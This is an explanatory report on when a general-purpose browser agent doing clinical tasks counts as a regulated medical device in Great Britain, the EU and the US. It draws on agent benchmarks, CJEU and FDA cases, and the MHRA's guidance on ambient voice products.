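# When a general-purpose browser agent doing clinical work counts as a regulated medical device

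## What browser agents are and what clinical work they can do

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading web pages and clicking and typing in them, as a person would. The best-known ones are general-purpose, meaning their makers offer them for any task and name no particular field of use. Clinic staff work with patient records in software, and where that software runs in a web browser, anyone with a login can hand the work to an agent.

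Medical device law covers software with a medical purpose, as well as instruments and implants. A company that builds software to sort test results by urgency expects to be regulated under that law. But a clinic can also sort those results with an agent sold for filling in forms and tidying calendars, whose maker does not expect to be regulated. Whether the agent then counts as a medical device, and who is legally responsible, depends on the country, the task and the uses the maker has offered it for.

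### How a browser agent works

Suppose a receptionist asks a browser agent to copy a patient's details into the cardiology referral form. The agent's software sends that instruction to a language model together with a view of the page open in the browser. The view is either a screenshot or the accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's buttons, fields and labels that browsers keep for screen-reading software. The model returns an action, such as clicking at a point on the screen, typing into a field, scrolling or downloading a file. Ordinary automation software performs the action, then the model gets a new view of the page and picks its next action.

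*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch et al., 2026) models this cycle as a decision process. At step t, the browser is in state s_t, and the agent sees only part of it, the observation o_t = O(s_t). The agent picks an action a_t, and the browser moves to a new state s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t). The run ends when the model issues a "done" action or reaches its step limit. The partial view matters in a clinic because a patient's record may run to dozens of screens, and the agent has only the current one plus whatever it noted from earlier ones.

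The agent checks its work in the same way. If the form rejects a date, the error message appears in the next view, and the model has to detect it. Nothing in the cycle requires a human, so whoever deploys the agent has to add the approval step. For practical use, *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) recommends restricted permissions, user confirmation for sensitive actions, and logging. In the referral example, the agent would fill in the form and stop before pressing "submit". A receptionist who looks at the finished form can spot a wrong telephone number, but she can't tell from the form that the agent never opened a relevant letter.

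Software can also reach a record system through a dedicated interface. Under FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data, a program sends a structured request, such as one for a patient's current medicines, and gets structured data back. The program can make only the requests the interface offers. Bedi and colleagues point out that many administrative systems in healthcare are old and have no such interface, which is much of the appeal of an agent that works through the screen. However, that agent can reach everything its login gives it access to.

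A product built for one clinical task is different again. For example, the maker of software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans names that task and tests the software on it. General AI companies have started to move in that direction. In January 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare, a set of tools for using its Claude models for "medical purposes". OpenAI presents its GPT-6 Astra model more broadly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes online forms, customer records and calendars among its examples of computer use. A clinic's forms, records and calendars look much the same on a screen, but the law gives great weight to whether a company offers its model for medical purposes or for general use.

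### One login, eight tasks

The rest of the discussion uses one example, in which a hospital clinic gives a general-purpose browser agent a login to its record system and assigns it eight tasks.

| Task | What the agent reads | What it writes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Book an appointment | The request and the clinic calendar | A calendar entry | Reception staff, who see the entry |
| 2. Copy patient details into a referral form | Name, date of birth, contact details, history | A form for another department | The clinician who signs the referral |
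| 3. Summarise a record before a visit | Notes, letters and results | A short text for the clinician | The clinician, if they compare it with the record |
| 4. Enter diagnosis codes already stated in the notes | The notes | Entries in the code fields | A clinical coder, who samples the entries |
| 5. Sort incoming test results by urgency | New results and perhaps the patient's history | A ranking or priority label | The clinician, who opens results in the agent's order |
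| 6. Draft a letter that suggests a treatment change | Notes, results, current medicines | A draft letter | The clinician, who edits and signs it |
| 7. Renew a prescription or order a test after a clinician approves | The request, the medicines list, recent results | A live order | The clinician, before the agent submits |
| 8. The same as task 7, with no review | The same | The same | Nobody, before the order takes effect |

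The software is identical in all eight rows, and only the instruction and the human check differ. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026), a survey of the instruction packages that set agents up for healthcare work, provides two scales that help classify the tasks. One measures autonomy, from a passive tool to an agent that acts without confirmation. The other measures effect on clinical decisions, graded as none, informs, influences or drives. Booking would be graded "none" and the summary "informs". Sorting results probably influences a decision, since it determines which patient the clinician thinks about first. In task 8 the agent drives the decision. Tasks 7 and 8 end with the same order being placed on the same screen, and differ only in that a clinician approves the order in task 7.

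The checks in tasks 3 and 5 are weaker than they look. A clinician reading a summary sees only what the agent included, so nothing on the page shows that an allergy was left out. Similarly, an urgent result that the agent ranked low looks like any other low-ranked result until someone opens it.

### How well agents do this work

Agents are already strong at general computer work. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *cua-speedrun* that agents have passed human performance on many standard benchmarks, and they name speed and cost as a key remaining barrier to wide use. OSWorld 2.0 is a newer benchmark of 108 long tasks on a live computer. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available partial credit on it and completed 41.7% of tasks in full. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the same benchmark, at about 40 minutes a task.

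In April 2026, Bedi and colleagues at Stanford published HealthAdminBench, a benchmark for agents doing healthcare administration. They watched hospital staff work for more than 100 hours, then wrote 135 tasks for four simulated websites (a record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service). Sixty tasks concern prior authorisation, which means getting an insurer's agreement before treatment. Another sixty concern claims that an insurer has refused, and fifteen concern orders for equipment such as feeding pumps. The tasks have 1,698 subtasks in total, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of its subtasks. Automatic checks mark 1,177 subtasks, and a language model marks the other 521, agreeing with human reviewers 93.3% of the time.

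The Stanford team tested seven set-ups of five models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's own computer-use software, completed 36.3% of tasks. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's equivalent completed 26.7%, although it passed more subtasks than any other set-up, 82.8%. In Stanford Medicine's *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026), the senior researcher Nigam Shah called the difference between task and subtask success rates "a huge gap". Some of the gap arises because an agent must pass every subtask to complete a task, and tasks have between twelve and thirteen subtasks on average. Opus 4.6 passed 78.4% of subtasks, so if its errors were independent, it would complete only about one task in twenty. It did much better, presumably because its errors were concentrated in the harder tasks.

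Performance also depended on the kind of step. Opus 4.6 passed 96.5% of the subtasks for finding information and 88.9% of those for filling in forms, the skills that tasks 2 and 4 in the clinic need. It passed 61.3% of the subtasks for clinical reasoning, such as noticing that a procedure does not match the diagnosis. Those reasoning steps appear in 60% of the prior authorisation tasks and 71.7% of the refused-claim tasks. Work that a hospital classes as administration can therefore involve considerable clinical judgement, which makes it harder to decide which uses of an agent are "merely clerical".

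Bedi and colleagues traced most failures to three behaviors. Agents rarely went back to the patient's record when an insurer's portal required information from it. They skipped file downloads and uploads even when the task depended on them. They also lost facts from earlier screens because they had not written them in the scratch space provided.

An agent's set-up can affect its performance as much as the model does. In the researchers' own software, Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of tasks from screenshots and 51.9% when it received the accessibility tree. Hospital systems often do not expose the tree in so clean a form. Steel.dev's public leaderboard, *HealthAdminBench* (2026), lists two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with the same score of 51.9% in Anthropic's own version of the test. Anthropic gave them written guidance for each portal, ran each task once and used Opus 4.8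 as the grader, so these scores are not directly comparable with Stanford's.

*MedCUA-Bench* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on clinical care rather than billing. It has 18 scenarios across ten medical domains, from outpatient clinics to intensive care, built with help from two practising physicians. Fifteen scenarios imitate clinical software, two use a real medical image viewer, and one runs OpenEMR, a real open-source record system. Each of the 216 tasks comes in two versions, one stating the goal as a senior clinician might and one spelling out the steps, which makes 432 instances. Agents worked from screenshots alone and had 30 steps per attempt.

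Of 23 agents, GPT-5.4 had the highest success rate at 54.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 52.6%. On OpenEMR, no agent exceeded 8.3%. That figure seems to rest on two successes in 24 attempts, so it is imprecise, but the drop from the imitation screens (54.7% for GPT-5.4) is too large to be chance. Yu and colleagues attribute it to nested menus, pop-up windows, strict validation and small click targets. One trained person succeeded in 83.3% of 24 pilot runs.

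The two best agents ran out of steps in about 43% of attempts. More steps might not have helped, since successful runs took a median of seven actions. In just over half of their failures, closed-source agents kept trying new actions without reaching the goal. Open-source agents mostly failed by repeating the same actions or never producing one that the test software could read. Across 9,936 attempts, the checker recorded no critical safety violations, the kind that might directly harm a patient. Yu and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this, because most agents got stuck before they reached a screen where they could do harm. They expect confident wrong actions to replace timeouts as agents improve. That would be worse for a clinic in one respect, because staff are more likely to notice that a referral never went out than that a finished one contains another patient's history.

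On a related test, a leaderboard from the Stanford research group HealthRex, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 completed only 28.0% of the tasks in all three of three attempts. WBOC's *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows*, a May 2026 press release on a benchmark named CHI-Bench, reports a best single-attempt score of 28%, and under 4% when an agent had to handle 25 cases in one session, which is closer to the work of a clinic inbox.

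### Evidence of use in hospitals and clinics

There is much less published evidence about how clinics use agents than about what agents can do in tests. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies published up to July 2026, most of which relied on public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data or small expert evaluations. The review excludes studies of general-purpose agents without a substantive medical application. A survey of research would also miss a receptionist who starts using a browser agent without telling anyone.

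MedAgentBench, a Stanford benchmark, tests AI agents through a dedicated interface. Kameron Black, who worked on it, believes agents may be ready for basic clinical "housekeeping" sooner than people had expected, under conditions that include deliberate design and consent (Stanford HAI, *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*). Independent testing on the systems that hospitals use remains difficult because the software is proprietary and the data are private. *Screen2Bench* (Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues, 1 December 2026) notes that three developers supply the record systems of more than 80% of US non-federal acute care hospitals. It proposes rebuilding such software from screen recordings so that researchers can test agents on the copies.

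### What device status changes

If a product counts as a medical device in the UK, the EU or the US, its manufacturer has to answer for errors like these. The manufacturer is the person or organisation legally responsible for the device, which need not be the one that wrote the software. Broadly, it must have evidence that the device is safe and works as claimed before selling it, run a quality system (documented procedures for design, testing, changes and complaints), report serious incidents to the regulator, and put its name on the product so that hospitals know whom to contact. The details vary with the country and the risk, and US law exempts many low-risk devices from some of these duties. The maker of an agent that is not a device has none of these duties under device law. Other law still applies, but gaps in oversight remain.

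Regulators make two separate decisions to determine which duties apply. The first, qualification, is whether a product is a medical device, which depends on whether it has a medical purpose, such as the diagnosis, monitoring or treatment of disease. The second, classification, is which risk class the device falls in, and so how strict the checks on it are. Independent organisations certify higher-risk devices in the EU, where they are called notified bodies, and in Great Britain, where they are called approved bodies. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration reviews these devices.

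Whether a tool qualifies as a medical device has to be settled before its risk class. A tool that only books appointments does not qualify, so it has no risk class, however much harm a missed appointment may do. A tool that suggests treatment changes may well qualify, and its class then depends on factors such as how serious the condition is and how far the clinician relies on the suggestion. People who call an agent "low-risk" sometimes mean that it is not a device, but the term properly describes a device in the lowest class, whose manufacturer still has legal duties.

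## How the law decides what a product is intended for

The same browser agent can book appointments or suggest treatment changes, so a regulator cannot tell from the code whether it has a medical purpose. In the UK, the EU and the US, regulators and courts ask what the company behind the product intends people to use it for. They infer this from evidence, and the three systems differ mainly in which evidence they accept.

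### Three definitions

Great Britain defines a medical device in regulation 2 of *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002* (2002), which follows the wording of EU directive 93/42. The EU has since replaced that directive with *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR. US law defines a device in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The US rule on how to prove intention is *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), at 21 CFR 801.4 in the Code of Federal Regulations.

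| | Great Britain | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose intention counts | The manufacturer's | The manufacturer's | That of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling |
| Purposes that make a product a device | Diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease; similar work on injuries; investigating or changing anatomy or a physiological process; controlling conception | Broadly the same, plus predicting disease and giving a prognosis | Diagnosing disease or other conditions; curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease; affecting the body's structure or functions |
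| Evidence of intention | Labelling, instructions, promotional materials | Label, instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, clinical evaluation | Any relevant evidence, including claims, design and the circumstances of sale |
| General-purpose software | No express rule in the definition | Not a device, even in a healthcare setting (Recital 19) | No equivalent sentence, though Congress has excluded some software functions |

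None of the three lists includes running a clinic. Booking an appointment or copying an address into a form is not diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, so advertising an agent for those jobs does not make it a medical device. The lists differ slightly. The EU's includes prediction and prognosis, as the European Commission (2025) restated when it proposed amendments to the MDR. A tool that ranks test results by how likely each patient is to deteriorate therefore fits the EU list more easily than the British one.

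Of the three, only the MDR deals with general-purpose software directly. Under Recital 19, software is a device when its manufacturer "specifically" intends it for a listed medical purpose, while "software for general purposes, even when used in a healthcare setting" is not. Recitals are part of a regulation's preamble, and courts use them to interpret the binding articles but don't apply them as rules. Even so, Recital 19 strongly supports a browser agent vendor's argument that its product is not a device. Article 4 lets the Commission decide whether a product or category of products is a device, but the Commission must apply the same definition, so it too would have to find that the manufacturer intends a medical purpose.

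### What counts as evidence

European law judges a product's intended purpose by what the manufacturer says about it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) looks at the information the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in "promotional or sales materials or statements", and in the clinical evaluation, which is its assessment of the clinical evidence for a device. The British definition covers labelling, instructions and promotional materials but doesn't mention statements, and the difference probably matters. If a sales representative tells a hospital that an agent can sort blood results by urgency, that is a sales statement under the MDR, but a British lawyer might argue that a conversation is not promotional material.

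Neither text mentions what customers do with the product. If the clinic tells its agent to put every potassium result above 6 mmol/L at the top of the list, that instruction is not data supplied by the manufacturer, so it does not change the agent's intended purpose.

The British regulator, the MHRA, expects the maker of a software device to state what the product does, whom it benefits, who should use it and where (*Crafting an intended purpose*, 2023). This framework assumes a product with a particular use, but the maker of a general-purpose agent could truthfully say only that it does almost anything, for almost anyone, almost anywhere.

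In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the courts can look beyond a company's claims about a product to its "design or composition" and the circumstances of its distribution. When FDA amended its rule on intended use in 2021, it rejected requests to limit the evidence to promotional claims. It argued that such a limit would let a company escape regulation by omitting claims or printing false ones (Federal Register, 2021). The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In 2000, four dissenting justices observed that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed", but the majority declined to decide. Lower courts have mostly agreed with FDA.

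In a 1992 case from Puerto Rico, a company argued that it did not intend its latex gloves for medical procedures. The court considered who bought the gloves and how the company stored them, and held that they were devices. The only customer was the US government, which bought them solely for medical use, and the company stored them with a type of cornstarch used only for medical gloves.

A product's design can also be evidence of its intended use. One of FDA's examples is a stent whose size suits a different use from the one its maker states. A built-in routine for reading medication charts would be similar evidence about an agent, but the ability to click and type on any web page would not. FDA also accepts that claims matter most for a product such as honey, which has no therapeutic effect of its own. A general agent is more like honey than like the products in many of FDA's cases, such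 as pills labeled as herbal supplements that contained the active ingredient of Viagra.

A vendor may also know that clinics use its agent to sort test results. Under a proviso in Rule 801.4, a firm does not intend a new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health professionals use its device that way. This protects the maker of an authorised blood pressure monitor who hears that it is being used for something other than its intended purpose (off-label use). But the proviso covers only devices that FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or has exempted from notification before sale. FDA adds in a footnote that the protection does not extend to products not already legally marketed for at least one medical use. A general browser agent is not marketed for any medical use, so its vendor has less protection on this point than a device manufacturer.

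FDA judges intended use on all the facts, so a vendor's knowledge that customers use its product clinically is not decisive. Trial judges have told juries to ask what "a reasonable person would conclude" the seller intended. If most customers use an agent for shopping and spreadsheets, a reasonable person would probably not conclude that the vendor intends it for sorting test results, even if the vendor knows that a few clinics use it that way. The answer might change if the vendor's staff helped those clinics set it up.

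### Brain Products and Snitem

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) worked out the European test in two cases under the old directive. Because British law still follows that directive's wording, both cases are useful in Britain too.

ActiveTwo, made by the Dutch company BioSemi, records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers use it to study cognition, and BioSemi did not design it for diagnosis or treatment, according to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012). BioSemi stated on its website that the product was not for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, sued in Germany, arguing that ActiveTwo needed certification as a medical device whatever its maker intended. Brain Products lost at first instance and on appeal, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice had doubts and referred the question to the CJEU, according to Building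 Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole*.

The doubts had a basis in the text, because the directive's list of purposes includes investigating a physiological process, with no mention of disease or patients. Recording brain signals fits that wording exactly. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, warned that such a reading would keep research products off the market. A device can be certified only if its risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient. William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* explains that a healthy volunteer in an experiment is not a patient, so nobody could weigh the risks against those benefits.

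In November 2012 the CJEU ruled that the Medical Devices Directive covers only products whose manufacturers intend them for a medical purpose. BioSemi's ActiveTwo records the same kinds of signal as hospital equipment, but under this rule it could stay outside device law because BioSemi did not offer it for medical use. The ruling is a strong precedent for agent vendors because ActiveTwo has far closer links to medicine than a web browser does.

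Five years later, in Snitem, the CJEU considered software that was plainly for doctors. France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, and Philips France challenged the requirement, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017). The case depended on whether such software was a medical device under EU law, because a device with the EU's CE mark can circulate without a national certificate. The software used a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, but did not act on the patient's body.

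According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2018), the CJEU held that software must meet two conditions to be a medical device, one on its objective and one on its resulting action. The manufacturer must intend the software for a specifically medical purpose, and use in a medical context is not enough. The resulting action need not occur in or on the human body. The prescribing software in the case, which gave doctors warnings, met both conditions. Software that only stores or displays patient data, without evaluating it, is not a device, according to Ebers in *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation* (2024).

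An agent can renew a prescription by copying last month's dose into the order form, which involves no evaluation of the patient. It can also compare the dose with the patient's kidney function and warn the clinician if it looks too high, much as the French software did. This check meets the condition on action. But if the vendor never offered the check and a clinician requested it on their own initiative, the condition on the objective fails, so the agent is not a medical device even though it performed the same function.

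The CJEU returned to the definition in July 2026, this time under the MDR, in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24). The case concerned blank wristbands on which hospitals print names or barcodes to identify patients (Cuatrecasas, *Is my product a medical device*, 2026). A German court asked whether the maker's advertising stated an intended purpose and, if so, whether the wristbands were devices. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the CJEU confirmed that the maker's stated purpose is only one element of the definition. The product must also objectively perform a function for one of the listed medical purposes, according to Sidley, another law firm.

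The German firm Heuking (2026) concludes that manufacturers can still mention patient safety or error rates in their advertising. A vendor that advertises fewer mix-ups between patients in referral forms is therefore probably not claiming a medical purpose. British courts may follow this judgment but don't have to, since it postdates Brexit. The judgment mainly limits when a medical-sounding claim can make a product a medical device. The harder case for agents is a product that performs a medical function while its maker denies any medical purpose.

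### When a disclaimer works and when it fails

Ebers, a professor of IT law, warned in 2024 that under the MDR's wording a product can objectively serve medical purposes and still escape regulation because its manufacturer describes it differently, and that more and more manufacturers try this. He thinks the labelling rules restrain manufacturers somewhat, because they require them to state contraindications, the patient group and known risks. However, those rules apply to device manufacturers, so they do little to restrain a company that denies its product is a device.

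German law goes further. In its own ruling on ActiveTwo, the Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer's restriction on the use of its product must be comprehensible and not arbitrary. If the restriction is arbitrary, the product's objective purpose counts instead. BioSemi's restriction is comprehensible, since researchers did buy ActiveTwo for experiments. Ebers noted that the CJEU had regularly stressed the manufacturer's own purpose but had not yet faced a likely case of evasion. He suggested that it might draw on its case law against the abuse of rights if it did. *Diagramm Halbach* does not seem to have settled this, because it concerned a maker whose advertising emphasised the medical setting.

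A disclaimer also fails when the rest of the product contradicts it. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app with an estimated five million downloads. New users first see a notice that the app is no substitute for professional medical advice. The app then offers an "AI Doctor", a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, presents itself as a specialist, and suggests diagnoses and treatments. When the researchers described shortness of breath and chest pain after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and did not mention a possible blood clot in the lung.

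Freyer and colleagues judged the app to be a medical device because of its claimed medical purpose, despite the notice. They listed 16 health applications built on language models and found that none had device approval in the EU or the US. The app's developer, a Hong Kong company, called its chatbot a doctor, but OpenAI did not, so a European regulator cannot infer the intended purpose of GPT-4 from the developer's claim.

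The clearest American example is Blood Pressure Insights, a feature of Whoop's fitness wristband that gives users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* reports that Whoop's blog post said the feature "is not a medical device and cannot diagnose or manage medical conditions". Whoop told FDA that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis, and that the feature fell under an exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle.

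FDA disagreed in July 2025, arguing in its *Warning Letter* (2025) that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, whatever the accompanying text. It pointed to the design, which showed the reading on a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange, and to Whoop's promise of "medical-grade" insights. It had also cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices although their labels did not mention diagnosis. FDA found that the disclaimers did not outweigh these factors, and cited people using the feature to monitor their hypertension to show that the disclaimers did not work. Under the European definitions, such users' behaviour would not be evidence of the manufacturer's purpose.

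Whoop kept the feature running and publicly defended it as a wellness tool that did not diagnose or treat any condition, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. In January 2026, FDA departed from the position it had taken against Whoop and issued revised guidance that allows non-invasive products to estimate blood pressure for wellness uses, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains. Among other conditions, the product must not pose a safety risk or substitute for an authorised device, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026).

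FDA closed the case in June 2026, which Whoop's chief executive called "a major development". The closure was a commercial victory, but it does not show that the disclaimer worked. FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) cites Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling, as well as the new guidance. FDA committed not to enforce the device rules against the modified feature, but did not find that the feature is not a device. This is enforcement discretion, a regulator's choice not to enforce rules that may legally apply.

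A browser agent is in a better position than Whoop in one respect, because a blood pressure estimate has an obvious medical use before anyone types an instruction, while a filled-in web form does not. This advantage shrinks with every clinical feature a vendor adds. If a vendor added a ready-made button for ranking laboratory results, FDA could reason about the button as it did about the coloured gauge, and a disclaimer in the terms of service would probably not outweigh the button.

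### What agent vendors claim

Much of what agent vendors tell hospitals to win their business has no effect on device status. Device law depends on claims of a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, whereas a claim to serve hospitals only describes the customer. Claims about hospital administration fall between the two and can extend into clinical work. The table sorts some typical statements, with invented wording.

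| Statement by a vendor | Effect in Great Britain and the EU | Effect in the US |
|---|---|---|
| "Fills in forms and manages calendars on any website" | Points away from a medical purpose | Points away |
| "Used by leading hospitals" | Shows a medical setting, which is not enough | Weak evidence about the customers |
| "Speeds up referrals and insurance approvals" | Administrative, unless the agent also assesses the patient | Much the same |
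| "Shows you which test results need attention first" | Points towards a medical purpose | Points towards one |
| "Not for diagnosis or treatment" | Points away, if other statements agree | Points away, if design and circumstances agree |
| "A clinician must review any medical output" | Double-edged | Double-edged |

The last statement makes medical use safer, but it also shows that the vendor expects such use. A vendor that prohibits diagnostic use outright takes a consistent position, whereas one that permits it on condition that a professional checks the output has told customers that medical use is acceptable. That falls short of promoting the agent for diagnosis, and in Europe a condition in the terms of service is probably not enough by itself to establish an intended purpose. An American regulator, however, could consider the condition along with evidence of how the agent was designed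 and sold.

OpenAI gives online forms, customer records and calendars as examples for GPT-6 Astra. These examples are general, since they name no disease or patient. On that evidence, a clinic that uses the model to fill in referral forms is using general software in a healthcare setting, the situation Recital 19 describes. The examples are no evidence that OpenAI intends the model to sort test results.

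Anthropic is closer to the line, because it offers Claude for Healthcare for "medical purposes", a phrase that also appears in Recital 19 and that a regulator would notice. But a company can call something medical without offering it for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and the CJEU requires a specific purpose. The regulator would therefore have to examine what each tool does and what Anthropic says about it. A tool that interprets a laboratory result could count as a medical device while one that helps with an insurance claim does not, even though both come under the same brand.

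Intended use also depends on which product the claims describe. If Anthropic offers a set of healthcare tools and, separately, a general browser agent, a regulator applying the European definitions would look at the materials for the agent. The healthcare claims would count against the agent if Anthropic's own sales pages presented it as part of the set. Separating the products offers less protection in the US, where FDA can consider all the circumstances of sale. Anthropic's tests of its models on HealthAdminBench show an interest in hospital paperwork, but they are weak evidence that it intends the models to diagnose or treat, because most of that benchmark concerns insurance.

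The same sorting works for Google, Perplexity or any other vendor of a browser agent. The useful evidence is the wording on the agent's own product page, its instructions, the sales team's promises to hospitals and, in the US, any features built for clinical work. A hospital logo on the home page adds little. Vendors can change these pages at any time, so a clinic that relies on them should keep dated copies from when it bought the agent.

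### Should the manufacturer's word decide?

The best argument for letting the maker's stated purpose decide is that a manufacturer has to know its duties before it sells anything. If a product's status depended on what buyers later did with it, a fully compliant company could be selling an illegal device overnight because a receptionist in another country gave its agent a new instruction. This could happen without any change to the agent itself or to the company's conduct. The same rule would make a spreadsheet a medical device whenever a nurse used it to calculate a dose.

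The Advocate General's point about research equipment also illustrates a practical argument against regulating every general agent as a device. Under Article 5 of the MDR, a device must meet the safety and performance requirements that apply to it, taking its intended purpose into account. Nobody can clinically evaluate software for "anything", because there is no patient group, condition or benefit to measure. Such regulation would not produce a meaningful safety test, and it might lead vendors to block hospitals altogether, even for paperwork that agents could do safely.

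One objection to judging intended use only by a manufacturer's claims is that the patient's risk depends on the task the product performs. A wrong ranking of test results delays treatment by the same amount whether or not the vendor advertised the ranking. Manufacturers also have an interest in wording their claims to minimize regulation. In arguing against a claims-only test, FDA cited the case of a man who imported the cough medicine ingredient dextromethorphan and sold it for recreational use. Five customers died during the four months his company operated. Dextromethorphan was not a controlled drug, so prosecutors relied on FDA's jurisdiction over drugs, which depends on intended use. FDA argued that limiting the evidence to promotional claims would weaken its power to act against sellers like him.

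Browser agents strengthen this objection, though their vendors are not hiding anything. Physical design limits what most products can do, so a label that names one use usually leaves out only a few others. ActiveTwo, for example, could record signals but not order a drug. A general agent can perform all eight of the clinic's tasks on the day of purchase, including placing a live order with no review, so the vendor's description leaves out far more of what the product can do than a conventional label does.

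*Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues, 2026) warns that certification requirements may also apply to general AI tools when people use them for medical purposes beyond their intended use. If this refers to the vendor's duties, it is hard to reconcile with Recital 19. It is more persuasive as a warning to hospitals, which may take on a manufacturer's duties when they give a general tool a medical purpose.

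The certainty argument seems stronger for an agent that its maker sells for everything, since there is no better-defined purpose to test. It weakens as the vendor adds clinical features or tailors its sales pitch to hospitals, because each step makes the range of uses narrower and easier to evaluate. The German test against arbitrary restrictions accounts for this difference better than a simple choice between the maker's word and the user's conduct. Under that test, a vendor that sold a hospital edition labelled "not for medical use" would have to explain what hospitals were buying it for. Handling bookings and insurance forms would be a good explanation, but a poor one if the edition also ranked test results.

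## How Great Britain treats each task

AI scribes already do some of the work on the clinic's list. They listen to consultations and write transcripts or summaries, and makers are adding functions such as drafting letters and suggesting diagnosis codes. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA, the British regulator, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, its guidance on which of these products are medical devices. The MHRA wrote it for scribes and similar voice products, so it applies to browser agents only by analogy.

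Scribes resemble browser agents in what they do. Many scribes now run on general-purpose language models, as browser agents do, and one of the MHRA's examples is an "agent" that orders tests. The products differ more in what their makers intend, because a scribe's maker sells it for consultations, whereas a browser agent's maker sells it for anything. The examples therefore show how the MHRA would probably treat a product whose maker offers it for one of the eight tasks. The MHRA may treat a general agent differently when a clinic sets it to the same task.

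The MHRA describes the guidance as its current thinking. The binding law is still the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, under which a manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional materials determine a product's intended purpose.

### The MHRA's nine examples

The MHRA describes five products that are not devices and four that are.

| Example | What the product does | Clinician reviews? | New clinical information? | Device? |
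|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes a consultation | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Summarises a consultation | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Turns what was said into entries for problem lists, medicines lists or order sets | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Suggests codes for conditions named aloud | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the consultation and the record | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | Summarises, with optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
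| 7 | Same as Example 2, but the maker advertises it as guiding diagnosis | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 | Saves notes to the record, then chooses and orders follow-up tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report and suggests diagnoses from test results | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Clinicians review the output in eight of the nine examples, including three of the four that count as devices, so review alone does not keep a product outside device law. Whether the product generates new clinical information and what its maker claims it does matter more.

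The coding product in Example 4 can fall inside or outside the MHRA's exclusion while showing the clinician the same code. If the clinician says "type 2 diabetes" during the consultation, the software may look up the matching code and remain excluded. If the clinician mentions only metformin and a high blood sugar result, software that proposes the diabetes code has worked out a diagnosis, which is new information, and the exclusion no longer covers it.

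Reference material does not count as new information about the patient. The MHRA does not treat software that reproduces a medical textbook as a device, even if a doctor uses it to make a diagnosis, because the doctor still relies on their own knowledge. By the same reasoning, an agent that opens a drug's dosing page gives reference information, while one that reads the patient's kidney results and proposes a lower dose makes a recommendation. In Example 9, the MHRA notes that the product shows little or none of its reasoning, so the clinician has to rely on the output. A maker that shows its product's full reasoning might have a better argument that the product is not a device, but the MHRA does not say that this would be enough.

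### Claims that make a product a device

Example 7 has the same functions as the summarising scribe in Example 2, but it is a medical device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". One such sentence on an agent vendor's product page could therefore make the agent a regulated device, without any change to the software.

The MHRA's reasoning is open to challenge, because under the CJEU's judgments in *Snitem* and *Diagramm Halbach*, what a product does matters as well as what its maker intends. Example 7 has "only administrative functionality", in the MHRA's words, so a maker could argue that an exaggerated advertisement is a matter for advertising law. The MHRA has a practical reason for its position, because hospitals that believe the advertisement may rely on the summaries for diagnosis without anyone having tested them for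 that use.

A disclaimer does not cancel a medical claim. The maker in Example 6 states that its product gives no clinical suggestions and warns on screen that the insights do not replace traditional diagnosis. The MHRA still treats it as a device, because the maker built the feature to suggest diagnoses and promotes it in sales material. The MHRA also lists sales presentations among the places where a claim can override a disclaimer. This limits the argument that British law ignores what sales staff tell a hospital, although an unrecorded phone call would still be hard to use as evidence.

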